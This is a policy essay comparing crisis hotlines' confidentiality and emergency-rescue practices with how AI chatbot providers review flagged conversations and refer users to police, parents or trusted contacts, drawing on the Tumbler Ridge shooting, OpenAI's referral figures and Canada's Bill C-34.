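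The same duty can arise before a caller has done anything. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a guide for the centres, defines risk as imminent when a person's present state is closely connected in time to actions that could lead to suicide. A counsellor may find imminent risk when a person wants to die, intends to do so and is capable of carrying it out. Desire alone is fairly common and isn't enough. If Ruth had said only that she wished she were dead, the counsellor would have asked more questions.

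In Britain or Ireland, Ruth might call Samaritans, whose volunteers listen without giving advice. Samaritans will consider telling someone else only if it is really worried about a caller and believes she can't make her own decisions, for example because she doesn't understand the risks. Ruth does understand them, so her refusal would normally stand. If she lost consciousness during the call, the volunteer could get an ambulance sent, provided Samaritans had information identifying her.

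Samaritans applies a different rule to children and may tell someone about any caller under 18. Under its safeguarding policy (Watts, 2023, *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy*), it raises concerns when an identifiable child or adult at risk faces serious harm. An "adult at risk" is someone whose need for care leaves them unable to protect themselves from abuse, a much narrower category than adults in danger.

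Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line founded in 2014, would not call an ambulance for Ruth unless she asked for one. Trans Lifeline's *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* explains that police usually come with the ambulance, that most departments don't require mental health training, and that officers sometimes use force, including deadly force, against people in crisis. Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library*, a guide to crisis services, defines such policies as applying regardless of age or situation. It separately marks services that generally follow them but make exceptions for minors and for threats to other people.

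So 988 would send Ruth an ambulance, Samaritans would probably send one only if she passed out, and Trans Lifeline would send one only if she changed her mind. All three call themselves confidential or are widely thought to be, and a frightened person is unlikely to compare their policies before calling.

### Who else can listen

Someone other than the person Ruth is speaking to may hear her call to 988, which she may not expect. A recorded greeting warns that calls may be monitored or recorded for quality, and 988 Lifeline notes that centres may also use recordings for training. Each centre has its own privacy policy, so who can hear her depends partly on which centre answers. According to 988 Lifeline's confidentiality statement, Vibrant, SAMHSA and the states can also receive records of individual contacts that include a ZIP code but not a name. Anyone else who wants the record of a call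 needs a court order.

Samaritans hides more from the listener. Its phones have no caller display, and volunteers who answer emails can't see the sender's address. The charity does hold phone numbers and email addresses. According to its privacy statement (Samaritans, 2025), it masks them, lets some authorised central staff access them, and unmasks them only through a documented process, such as a police request. It deletes emails and chats 30 days after the last contact. Staff and volunteers may listen in on live calls for training or quality, but Samaritans doesn't record audio.

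In 2021, The Independent's *Samaritans to ‘listen in’ on conversations* reported that Samaritans would start monitoring calls after allegations that some volunteers had used the service to meet vulnerable callers for sex. There had been 44 serious safeguarding incidents since 2017, compared with some 13 million calls. Before monitoring, the privacy that protected callers had also protected volunteers who abused them. Live monitoring makes such abuse harder and leaves no recording to leak, but supervisors can't later review a call that nobody monitored.

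988 checks its most serious decisions more systematically. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and a colleague of equal rank doesn't count. Ideally the supervisor approves a rescue before the counsellor requests it. A supervisor must also review every request for emergency services afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, even if the caller agreed to it. The review form records whether the counsellor tried to get consent, exhausted all other options and asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a document in which people with mental illness say how they want to be treated in a crisis. The centre must also try to confirm that the responders reached the person.

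The Nightline Association's *Third Party Disclosure Policy* requires British student helplines to tell callers before breaking confidence wherever possible, and to seek their consent. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) claims that most crisis hotlines' policies forbid telling callers once help is on its way. Concealing this deceives callers when they have most reason to trust the listener, though callers who know the police are coming may run away or attempt suicide sooner.

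### How often lines send help, and how often callers agree

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) gives the best description of what counsellors do when a caller is at imminent risk of suicide. The study covered eight centres in the Lifeline network, which later became 988. In 2012, 132 counsellors at these centres filled in a questionnaire after each call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk, for a total of 491 calls.

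| What happened | All 491 calls | 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Any emergency services sent | 43.4% | 76.8% |
| Risk fell enough that no emergency services were needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |

Even when trained people judged a caller to be in immediate danger, more than half of the calls ended without emergency services being sent. When the counsellor did send them, the caller had agreed in 44% of cases.

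The counsellor also seems to matter. Volunteers took some step without the caller's agreement on 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Counsellors took such steps on 18% of calls when the caller engaged well with them, and on 54% when the caller engaged poorly. The callers in the worst condition may also be the hardest to talk to, so these figures don't show that good listening prevents rescues. The figures also come from reports written after the call by the counsellors, who had an interest in showing they had done the right thing.

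Crisis lines rarely send emergency services when all calls are counted. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from Vibrant, combines centres' reports on almost two million calls between 2019 and 2023. Centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of these calls. They sent help without consent on about 0.8% of calls, and with consent about as often. In the remaining cases, roughly one dispatch in seven, responders couldn't find the person.

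Vibrant has good reason to publicise the 2% figure. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. But the 2% covers all calls, and many contacts come from people who are lonely, anxious or calling about somebody else. Among calls that the centres classed as imminent risk, the rate of rescue without consent was about one in four. That ratio is rough because, as Drapeau warns, the centres counted these categories separately and not always in the same way, but suicidal callers still have more reason to fear the police than the 2% suggests.

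What happens to Ruth also depends on who answers her call. In 2007, four centres in the network sent emergency services on 0.5% to 8.5% of their calls. Some of this gap reflects different callers. For *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016) listened to 241 calls at ten Californian hotlines and found that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57%. The hotlines also varied a great deal in how consistently they asked about suicide risk.

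Another source of variation is how people define imminence. Helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no firm consensus on its meaning and mostly used their own definitions, typically a plan with a date. In 2006, the psychiatrist Robert Simon argued that suicide risk changes from minute to minute, so any prediction of imminent suicide is an illusion. That seems too strong for someone like Ruth, who has already acted, but it is a fair warning about callers who have not.

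Evidence on outcomes is encouraging but excludes the cases in dispute. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. About 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. The study had no comparison group, and counsellors chose whom to approach at the end of a call. They did not approach anyone who required emergency services, so the study does not measure the effects of rescue.

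### Does confidentiality save lives?

Opponents of rescue without consent often defend confidentiality as a way of saving lives, as well as a right. They argue that people disclose suicidal thoughts only to someone they trust, and that disclosure lets somebody help them. On this view, each broken confidence frightens away other people who could have been helped, and a crisis line loses more lives this way than its rescues save.

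The premise about trust has the most direct evidence, though it doesn't come from crisis lines. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame was a much less common reason. Roughly half said they would be more honest if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. Because the study asked only people who had concealed their thoughts, it can't show how many others speak openly despite the same threat.

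In a randomised experiment, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 American adolescents listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or made no promise. Either promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive matters from 39% to about 47%. The share willing to come back was 72% when the doctor promised complete confidentiality and 62% when he mentioned exceptions. The teenagers were answering about an imagined visit, and none was known to be in crisis.

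So the claim should drop the word "only". Most of the effect in that experiment came from making a promise at all, and a good part of it remained when the doctor stated the exceptions. People also continue to contact 988, which is open about sending police. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 23.3 million contacts since July 2022. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that the threat of a breach makes some people say less or stay away.

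The premise that disclosure brings help is reasonable. The 2025 interviews support it, as do the 39% of imminent-risk calls in which the danger receded during the conversation. But some callers need more than a kind listener, as Ruth does if what she has done will kill her within the hour.

The Lifeline adopted its rescue policy after researchers had listened to lines that didn't intervene. In calls monitored at American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004, 33 callers had a suicide attempt in progress. The centres were known to have sent emergency services to six of them, and another eight changed their minds. Gould and colleagues report that the observers heard nothing that reduced the danger for the other 19.

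Supporters of rescue also point out that a wish to die often passes. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. Decades later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. They had not phoned anyone in confidence, so the study can't show whether breaking confidence deters callers, but it is evidence against the idea that people who are stopped will simply try again. Someone who rings a crisis line during an attempt is also presumably unsure about dying.

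The last step, that breaches cost more lives than they save, is where the argument is least secure. Both sides accept that there is some cost. The Lifeline's own rationale for its policy conceded that rescue without consent may be traumatising and may discourage people from seeking help again. The dispute is about size, and it helps to write it down. Suppose rescue without consent reaches R people and prevents a death that nothing gentler would have prevented for a share s of them. Suppose the policy also keeps D people away, and a conversation would have prevented a death for a share t of those. The policy then costs more lives than it saves if

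D·t > R·s

At the rate Drapeau reports, 100,000 calls involve about 830 rescues without consent. If one in ten of those rescues saves a life, the policy saves 83 people. If a conversation would save one in every 100 people who stay away, the policy would have to deter more than 8,300 people per 100,000 calls to do more harm than good. That figure falls to 1,660 if the people it deters are those in the greatest danger and a conversation would save one in 20 of them. The shares of people saved are invented, and the calculation leaves out deaths and injuries that the rescues themselves cause. But it does show that the two sides need to find out how many people stay away and how ill they are, which a poll about worries can't measure.

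Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on surveys and interviews with people who have sought help, and calls for an end to all intervention without consent. The numbers may well be different for trans callers, because an encounter with police can be more dangerous for them and word of a bad one spreads quickly in a small community. But Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* says operators are often trained to treat any mention of suicidal thoughts as requiring immediate intervention, which doesn't match 988's current policy or its 2% figure. Critics answer that 988 mostly changed the policy's wording. When 988 revised the policy in December 2022 and dropped the term "active rescue", the former crisis line director Jess Stohlmann-Rainey told Mad in America that it was functionally not that different.

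None of these studies compares deaths among callers to lines that send rescuers without consent and lines that don't. Researchers could come closer to that comparison by using the variation between 988 centres. If two centres with similar callers differ tenfold in how often they send police, researchers could follow both groups of callers and record who dies and who calls again.

For now, the argument from trust is strong against rescuing people on vague grounds, since few such rescues save anyone and each one still frightens others, but it is weak against rescue during a suicide attempt. It also supports telling callers in advance about the exceptions to confidentiality. The clients in the therapy study feared being hospitalized partly because they didn't know what would lead to it.

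### Crisis Text Line and the customer-service company

A crisis line can lose trust by sharing conversation data, as well as by sending someone to a caller's home. Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit that offers support by text message. In January 2022, Politico's Alexandra Levine reported that it had been sharing conversation data with Loris.ai, a company it had helped to create. Loris used what it learned from the data to make software for customer-service staff dealing with upset customers. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, and the two had shared a chief executive for a time.

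Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement by pointing out that it removed names and other identifying details before sharing anything, that its terms of service disclosed the sharing, and that Loris was supposed to bring in money for a free service. Critics replied that someone thinking about suicide will not read about fifty paragraphs of terms before texting, and that people can sometimes be identified even after such details are removed. Many thought it was wrong for a business to profit from such conversations at all. Within days of the article, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. danah boyd, a researcher on its board who had supported the arrangement, wrote publicly that she had been wrong.

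Nobody showed that Loris had identified any texter, so the anonymisation may have worked in that narrow sense. It did not address the complaint that texters had confided in a volunteer to get help in a crisis and the organisation had used their words for something else. 988 also passes on records without names, but it does so to evaluate its own service, which most callers would probably expect.

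AI companies are open to the same complaint when they use flagged conversations to improve their classifiers, or pay contractors to rate chats with the usernames removed. Using conversations for safety is much easier to defend than using them for a customer-service product, but users must still have been able to guess that purpose, or have been told about it briefly enough that they would read it.

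### What an AI provider can copy

Crisis lines' paperwork is the easiest of their practices for a provider to adopt. Each time the provider contacts an outsider, it could require a supervisor to review the case within 72 hours, using a form that records which gentler steps staff tried. It could also check whether help arrived, and publish such contacts as a share of all conversations, along with the share of those contacts to which the user agreed. 988's data are patchy (the number of centres reporting fell from as many as 92 to 20), but they are enough for outsiders to question its practices.

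Samaritans' masking would also work for flagged AI chats. Its volunteers do difficult work without knowing who is calling, and linking a conversation to a phone number takes a separate, documented step. A first reviewer of flagged chats could work the same way, as proposed in the earlier discussion of levels of disclosure.

Other parts of the crisis-line model depend on things an AI provider doesn't have. Ruth chose to call a line that exists for people who feel as she did. Someone who mentions despair to a chatbot while asking for help with a tax form hasn't made that choice, and may have picked a chatbot because they thought no person would hear. Samaritans lists its exceptions to confidentiality on its website, where people who are thinking about making contact can read them. A chatbot user has no similar moment to read the provider's exceptions unless the chatbot mentions them when the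 conversation turns serious.

Suicidal people also seem to make up a much smaller share of a chatbot's users than of a crisis line's callers. About one in five contacts to Samaritans comes from someone who feels suicidal, while OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures measure different things, but they differ more than a hundredfold, so a reviewer who used a crisis line's threshold would be wrong far more often.

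A 988 counsellor knows only a caller's phone number, or IP address in a chat, and whatever else the caller chooses to reveal, according to SAMHSA's *988*. An AI provider may already have the user's name, email address and payment details. It could find most of its users more easily than 988 finds some of its callers, which makes a rescue more likely to succeed but gives the user less control over whether one happens.

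The largest difference is that the counsellor is talking with the caller. She can ask Ruth whether she has hurt herself today, hear the answer, and spend forty minutes persuading her to unlock the front door. Nearly all the steps in 988's policy before the last resort are ones that only a person in the conversation can take. A reviewer can't ask anything, and reads the words afterwards, perhaps hours later, when the danger may have passed or the person may be dead.

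A reviewer's position is closer to that of a worried relative who calls 988 about someone else. In 2021 data from 163 centres, counsellors sent help without consent on 28% of imminent-risk calls from third parties and with consent on 16%. For imminent-risk calls overall, both rates were about 26%. Third parties may call about more serious cases, which would explain some of the difference. It is also harder to get someone's agreement without speaking to them, so under 988's policy counsellors should try to reach the person at risk directly before deciding anything.

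A provider could follow that rule only by contacting the user through the chatbot. When a reviewer is worried, the chatbot could ask how the user is doing now, offer a crisis line, and connect them to a trained person if they want. The provider would have to disclose that a human had read the conversation and prompted the question. Some users would get angry or stop typing, but the provider would at least have asked them before telling anyone else.

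## When a provider tells police, parents or a trusted contact

When asking the user is not enough, a provider can tell somebody outside the company. This is the most serious step on the escalation path because outsiders have powers a reviewer lacks. Police can arrest Daniel, and OpenAI can't undo the disclosure if it was wrong about him.

### Compelled, permitted and mandatory disclosure

American law has different rules for disclosures the government compels, disclosures a provider chooses to make in an emergency, and reports of apparent child sexual abuse material, which a provider must make.

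The government needs legal process to compel disclosure. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or search warrant before it gives an American agency basic account details, and a warrant or the equivalent before it gives the agency conversations. It notifies the user before disclosing data unless the law forbids this or notice could be dangerous, so Daniel might have time to call a lawyer.

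A provider doesn't need a court order to make a disclosure that the law permits. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars online services from voluntarily giving the government the contents of people's communications. It makes an exception when the service believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It's unclear whether a law written for email covers chatbot conversations, but OpenAI's policy uses nearly the same test. Police can ask for emergency disclosure if they explain why they have no time to get a warrant.

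OpenAI can also approach the police itself, which it calls a referral. It promises to notify users of government demands but not of referrals, so Daniel may first learn of a referral from the police.

The table combines counts from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with the referral figure that Rijo reported.

| Kind of disclosure | What starts it | OpenAI's count in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compelled | A government's legal demand | 620 requests for account data and 146 for content, January to June |
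| Permitted, at a government's request | An emergency request | 28 requests, January to June |
| Permitted, on OpenAI's initiative | OpenAI's own review | Over 200 referrals, July to September |
| Mandatory | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | 126,597 reports, January to June |

In one quarter, OpenAI made more referrals than it had received government requests for content in the previous six months. Police may now be more likely to learn what ChatGPT users typed through a referral than through a warrant, though most public debate about police and private data concerns warrants.

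### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The provider must report the material whether or not anyone is in immediate danger, and cannot withhold a report to protect the user's privacy.

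The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A company legally required to search might count as the government's agent, and courts could then exclude the evidence it found.

A company's failure to have a person check material before reporting it can also give the user a defence in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images and reported them without any employee opening them. A federal appeals court held that, because no employee had looked, police had needed a warrant to open the files themselves. Other appeals courts have ruled differently in similar cases.

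OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes an image classifier the company released in November 2026. In OpenAI's evaluation, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026), so its precision was nearly twice as high (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). A better detector can spare innocent users without missing more abuse, which adjusting an old detector's threshold can't do.

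OpenAI responds more gradually when a user tries to find such material through ChatGPT. It interrupts with a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated attempts may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

### How OpenAI's test for calling the police changed

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to the police. A small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and OpenAI may refer a case if the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. An adult who had just taken an overdose would therefore get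 advice and a helpline number from ChatGPT, whereas a 988 counsellor would send an ambulance as a last resort.

Many of the objections Al-Sibai collected concerned what happens after a provider calls the police. Armed police often handle mental health crises badly. Someone could also open an account in an enemy's name and type threats so that police raid the enemy's home, a form of the hoax known as swatting. A reviewer can partly guard against this by checking whether the account has a long, ordinary history and a payment card in the same name.

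OpenAI's April 2026 post describes a looser test. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the user need not mention a target, a means or a time. OpenAI had previously said only that it "may" notify police.

Suppose Daniel asks which car Ellis drives and when he usually leaves work, but never mentions a weapon or a day. A reviewer who needed all three details would have to drop the case, while one using the April test can infer the missing ones. Requiring fewer details also causes more false alarms, because more people who are writing fiction or venting will meet the test.

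In the earlier example, automated checks left reviewers with conversations from 81 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones. Suppose that under a strict test reviewers refer 30 of the dangerous people and 5 of the harmless ones, while under a flexible test they refer 60 of each. With the flexible test, they refer twice as many dangerous people, but half of all referrals send police to someone harmless, compared with one in seven under the strict test. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published real ones.

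Other companies describe their practice more briefly. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, so the policy can cover people who endanger only themselves. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with authorities to comply with the law or prevent harm. Both permissions are broad, and a user could not tell from either which conversations the company would report.

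### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI has never published the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, they described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees took them as a sign of real intent. Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in a memo to Canadian ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations multiple times in June 2025.

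Accounts differ on how the company decided. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers assessed the account for both rule violations and possible referral, and that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to The Peak, several employees urged senior leaders to contact the police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit filed in September that the review team recommended a referral and that leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that no court has tested these claims.

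By all accounts, software flagged her conversations and people at OpenAI read them. The company decided they fell below its threshold, so neither a weak detector nor a long review queue explains the failure.

The ban was also less effective than it seemed, because Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name was released. Banning a user without telling anyone leaves that person just as dangerous as before, and the company may lose its only way of seeing what they do next.

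O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. The attack came eight months after the ban, and a crisis-line counsellor would be wrong to call a danger eight months away imminent. If OpenAI would now call the police about such a case, its working test is closer to "credible and serious" than to "imminent and credible", and it should change its published wording to match.

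OpenAI had revised the criteria several months before the letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. O'Leary does not mention anyone applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company that loosens its threshold could recheck the serious cases it recently declined to refer. This would mean rereading some private conversations, but a reviewer has already opened them, and there should be few such cases.

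Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. The public knows that the owner of one banned account committed a massacre, but OpenAI hasn't published how many other accounts looked just as bad that month. If there were a thousand and only one led to an attack, a rule that caught Van Rootselaar would also have sent police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody. Some people would accept that to save eight lives, especially if most visits were short and polite, and others would not, but they need the actual number to debate it properly.

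It is also uncertain what a call to the police would have achieved. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the tragedy. That depends on how the police would have responded in June 2025 to violent scenarios that, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, included no date. They might have visited and left without taking any action, or found guns and removed them.

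### What followed in Canada

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI within two weeks of the attack. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that the ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not act quickly. In her letter the next day, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of OpenAI's automated systems. Altman later said he was "deeply sorry". British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

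British Columbia has also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history, and OpenAI refused. Weichel gives no reason, but OpenAI's policy on government requests would explain it, since the emergency is over and the policy otherwise requires legal process. OpenAI did give the second account to the police. Keeping the chats secret protected a user in June 2025, but now it mainly protects the company, which dozens of victims and relatives are also suing. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss those claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

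Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, in June. Section 51 of the first-reading text would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

The bill's duties for chatbots do not include calling the police, but section 58 requires a company to disclose its criteria for notifying police, "if any", how many notifications it made, and to which agencies. The regulator, but not the public, would see the circumstances of each case. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that the regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

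Regulations could still create a duty later without a new law. Section 52 allows them to require further measures when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and calling the police could presumably be one of those measures. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's account of testifying on the bill, brings up how many issues the bill leaves to regulation, and this seems to be one of the more important ones.

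Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that section 51 could send conversations to the RCMP because a "crisis intervention service" might include the police. That seems to misread the section, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, not to forward what the user wrote. The article's objection to section 58 is stronger. That section describes cases with "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious harm, a much lower threshold than an imminent and credible risk. If the guidelines adopted section 58's wording as a standard for referral, providers would report far more people to the police.

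British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). On December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

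### A farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI did report a user in Brazil to the FBI, which alerted the country's Ministry of Justice, as Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026) and Rijo report. In June 2026, state police in Espírito Santo arrested the user, a 36-year-old farmer, on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He had allegedly discussed this with ChatGPT over two months.

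He spent 54 days in custody. A court released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026) reports in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* that he was released because the investigation was delayed, so his release isn't evidence either way of whether he was dangerous. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

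If the lawyer is right about the files, the objection is a good one. Suppose a man types "yes, on Friday, while his mother is out". This is harmless if he is answering "When would you like to take him fishing?", and harmless, though unpleasant, if it is a line in a story that ChatGPT is helping him write. Chatbots ask follow-up questions, agree with their users and play along with fictions, so their replies can show who introduced an idea and whether both sides were treating it as invented. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to analyse whole conversations.

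The replies could also make things worse for him. If ChatGPT had asked whether this was a story and he had answered no, a prosecutor would want the court to see that exchange.

Differential disclosure gives OpenAI a decent reason to send little at first, since an officer deciding whether to check on a child tonight doesn't need two months of a man's private conversations. But the officer does need both sides of the exchange that caused the alarm, because one side alone can mislead. Deciding whether to keep someone in jail requires much more. A provider could send that exchange in full with its first referral, preserve the rest, and release it to the prosecution and the defence when a court orders it.

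The information passed through two national agencies before it reached the local police, and each recipient could act only on what it received. If OpenAI's reviewers had doubts about the case, they needed to include them with the messages. A referral should therefore state how confident the company is and what innocent explanations there might be for the conversation.

### What "over 200 referrals" leaves out

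OpenAI disclosed its figure on October 30 and claimed that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It linked two news reports as support. Rijo notes that one was about the Brazilian farmer, whom no court has convicted. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

The company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a named victim, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many conversations the total came from. A rise from 50 to 200 could mean that more users are dangerous, that the detectors improved, or that the threshold fell, and each would call for a different response.

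The two additional numbers that would help most are the share of referrals in which police found nothing to worry about and the number of people OpenAI reviewed, decided not to refer, and later learned had hurt someone. The first would show how often OpenAI sends officers to harmless people. Without the second, a company could make its referrals look excellent by referring only the most obvious cases.

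OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. The report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any error rates. Bill C-34 would at least require OpenAI to publish the number of notifications and the agencies that received them, unless naming the agencies could prejudice an investigation.

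### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, can receive alerts about possible signs of serious self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Trained reviewers look at a case before OpenAI sends an alert by email, text message or push notification. Parents cannot read the conversation, and OpenAI shares only what they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

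OpenAI's refusal to involve the authorities over self-harm applied to adults. In his 2025 post on teen safety, Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

Suppose Maya, who is 15, tells ChatGPT that she has been cutting herself and that her father would throw her out if he knew she had a girlfriend. Her father needs to know that she may be at risk, how urgent it is and how to talk to her, but not that she has a girlfriend. Even a carefully worded alert will make him ask why she is unhappy, and he may demand to see her phone. Software that detects self-harm could easily miss the sentence about her father, which is a strong reason to have a person read the exchange first. If the reviewer believes that her father is the danger, it would be better to alert a child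 protection agency or a crisis service.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI is working on similar alerts for teenagers whose accounts it pauses for repeatedly discussing violence. These alerts partly close the gap that Tumbler Ridge exposed, because someone close to the user learns of the ban.

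The self-harm alerts may not work well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning non-profit, simulated child users. In almost all the cases where a child appeared to be in crisis, parents received no notification. The group isn't neutral, since its earlier research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI, but bias would not easily explain so few alerts. The summary doesn't establish whether the software failed to detect the signs, which would call for a better detector, or a reviewer dismissed them, which would call for better training or more staff.

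### Trusted contacts for adults

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could notify when the user may need support. It did not say then what the contact would learn or whether a person would review the case first.

A trusted contact avoids much of the conflict over confidentiality because the user agrees in advance, while calm, and chooses who will be told. The feature is similar in this way to the psychiatric advance directives that 988 centres ask about. A trusted contact, such as a sister with a spare key, can also do more at midnight than a stranger at OpenAI, and is far less frightening than the police.

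A trusted contact feature won't reach everyone. Some people have nobody to name, and they are among those at highest risk. Others will never open the settings page. A contact can also become a danger to the user. For example, a woman who named her husband three years ago may now be asking ChatGPT how to leave him. The provider could ask users to confirm their contact every few months, and its reviewers should check whether the conversation concerns that person before they send anything.

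### Does the duty to warn apply to an AI provider?

British Columbia's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of negligence for not calling the police. The best-known legal argument for such a duty comes from therapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, who was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that her parents could sue the therapists. Its reasoning has four premises:

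1. People normally have no legal duty to control someone else or to warn that person's victims, unless they have a special relationship with one of them.
2. A therapist has such a relationship with a patient.
3. A therapist can sometimes tell, or by professional standards should be able to tell, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone.
4. Confidentiality matters, but it gives way when keeping it would endanger others. In the court's words, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

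The therapist must therefore take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else.

The second premise fits an AI provider worst. OpenAI has not examined Daniel, agreed to treat him or charged him for care, and he is one of hundreds of millions of users. A landlord who overhears a threat through a wall has no such duty either. But OpenAI runs a product in which people confide, scans what they write, pays mental health experts to assess the worst cases and can cut off a user's access. In some ways it has more control than an outpatient therapist does. Once trained staff have read Daniel's messages and debated whether he will kill Ellis, it is strange to call the company a bystander.

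The third premise is doubtful even for therapists, whose predictions of violence are often wrong. A reviewer has less to go on, because she can't watch the person's face or ask what he meant, and nearly all the flags she starts with are false. So the premise fails for most flagged conversations, though it may hold for the few that remain flagged after a deep investigation.

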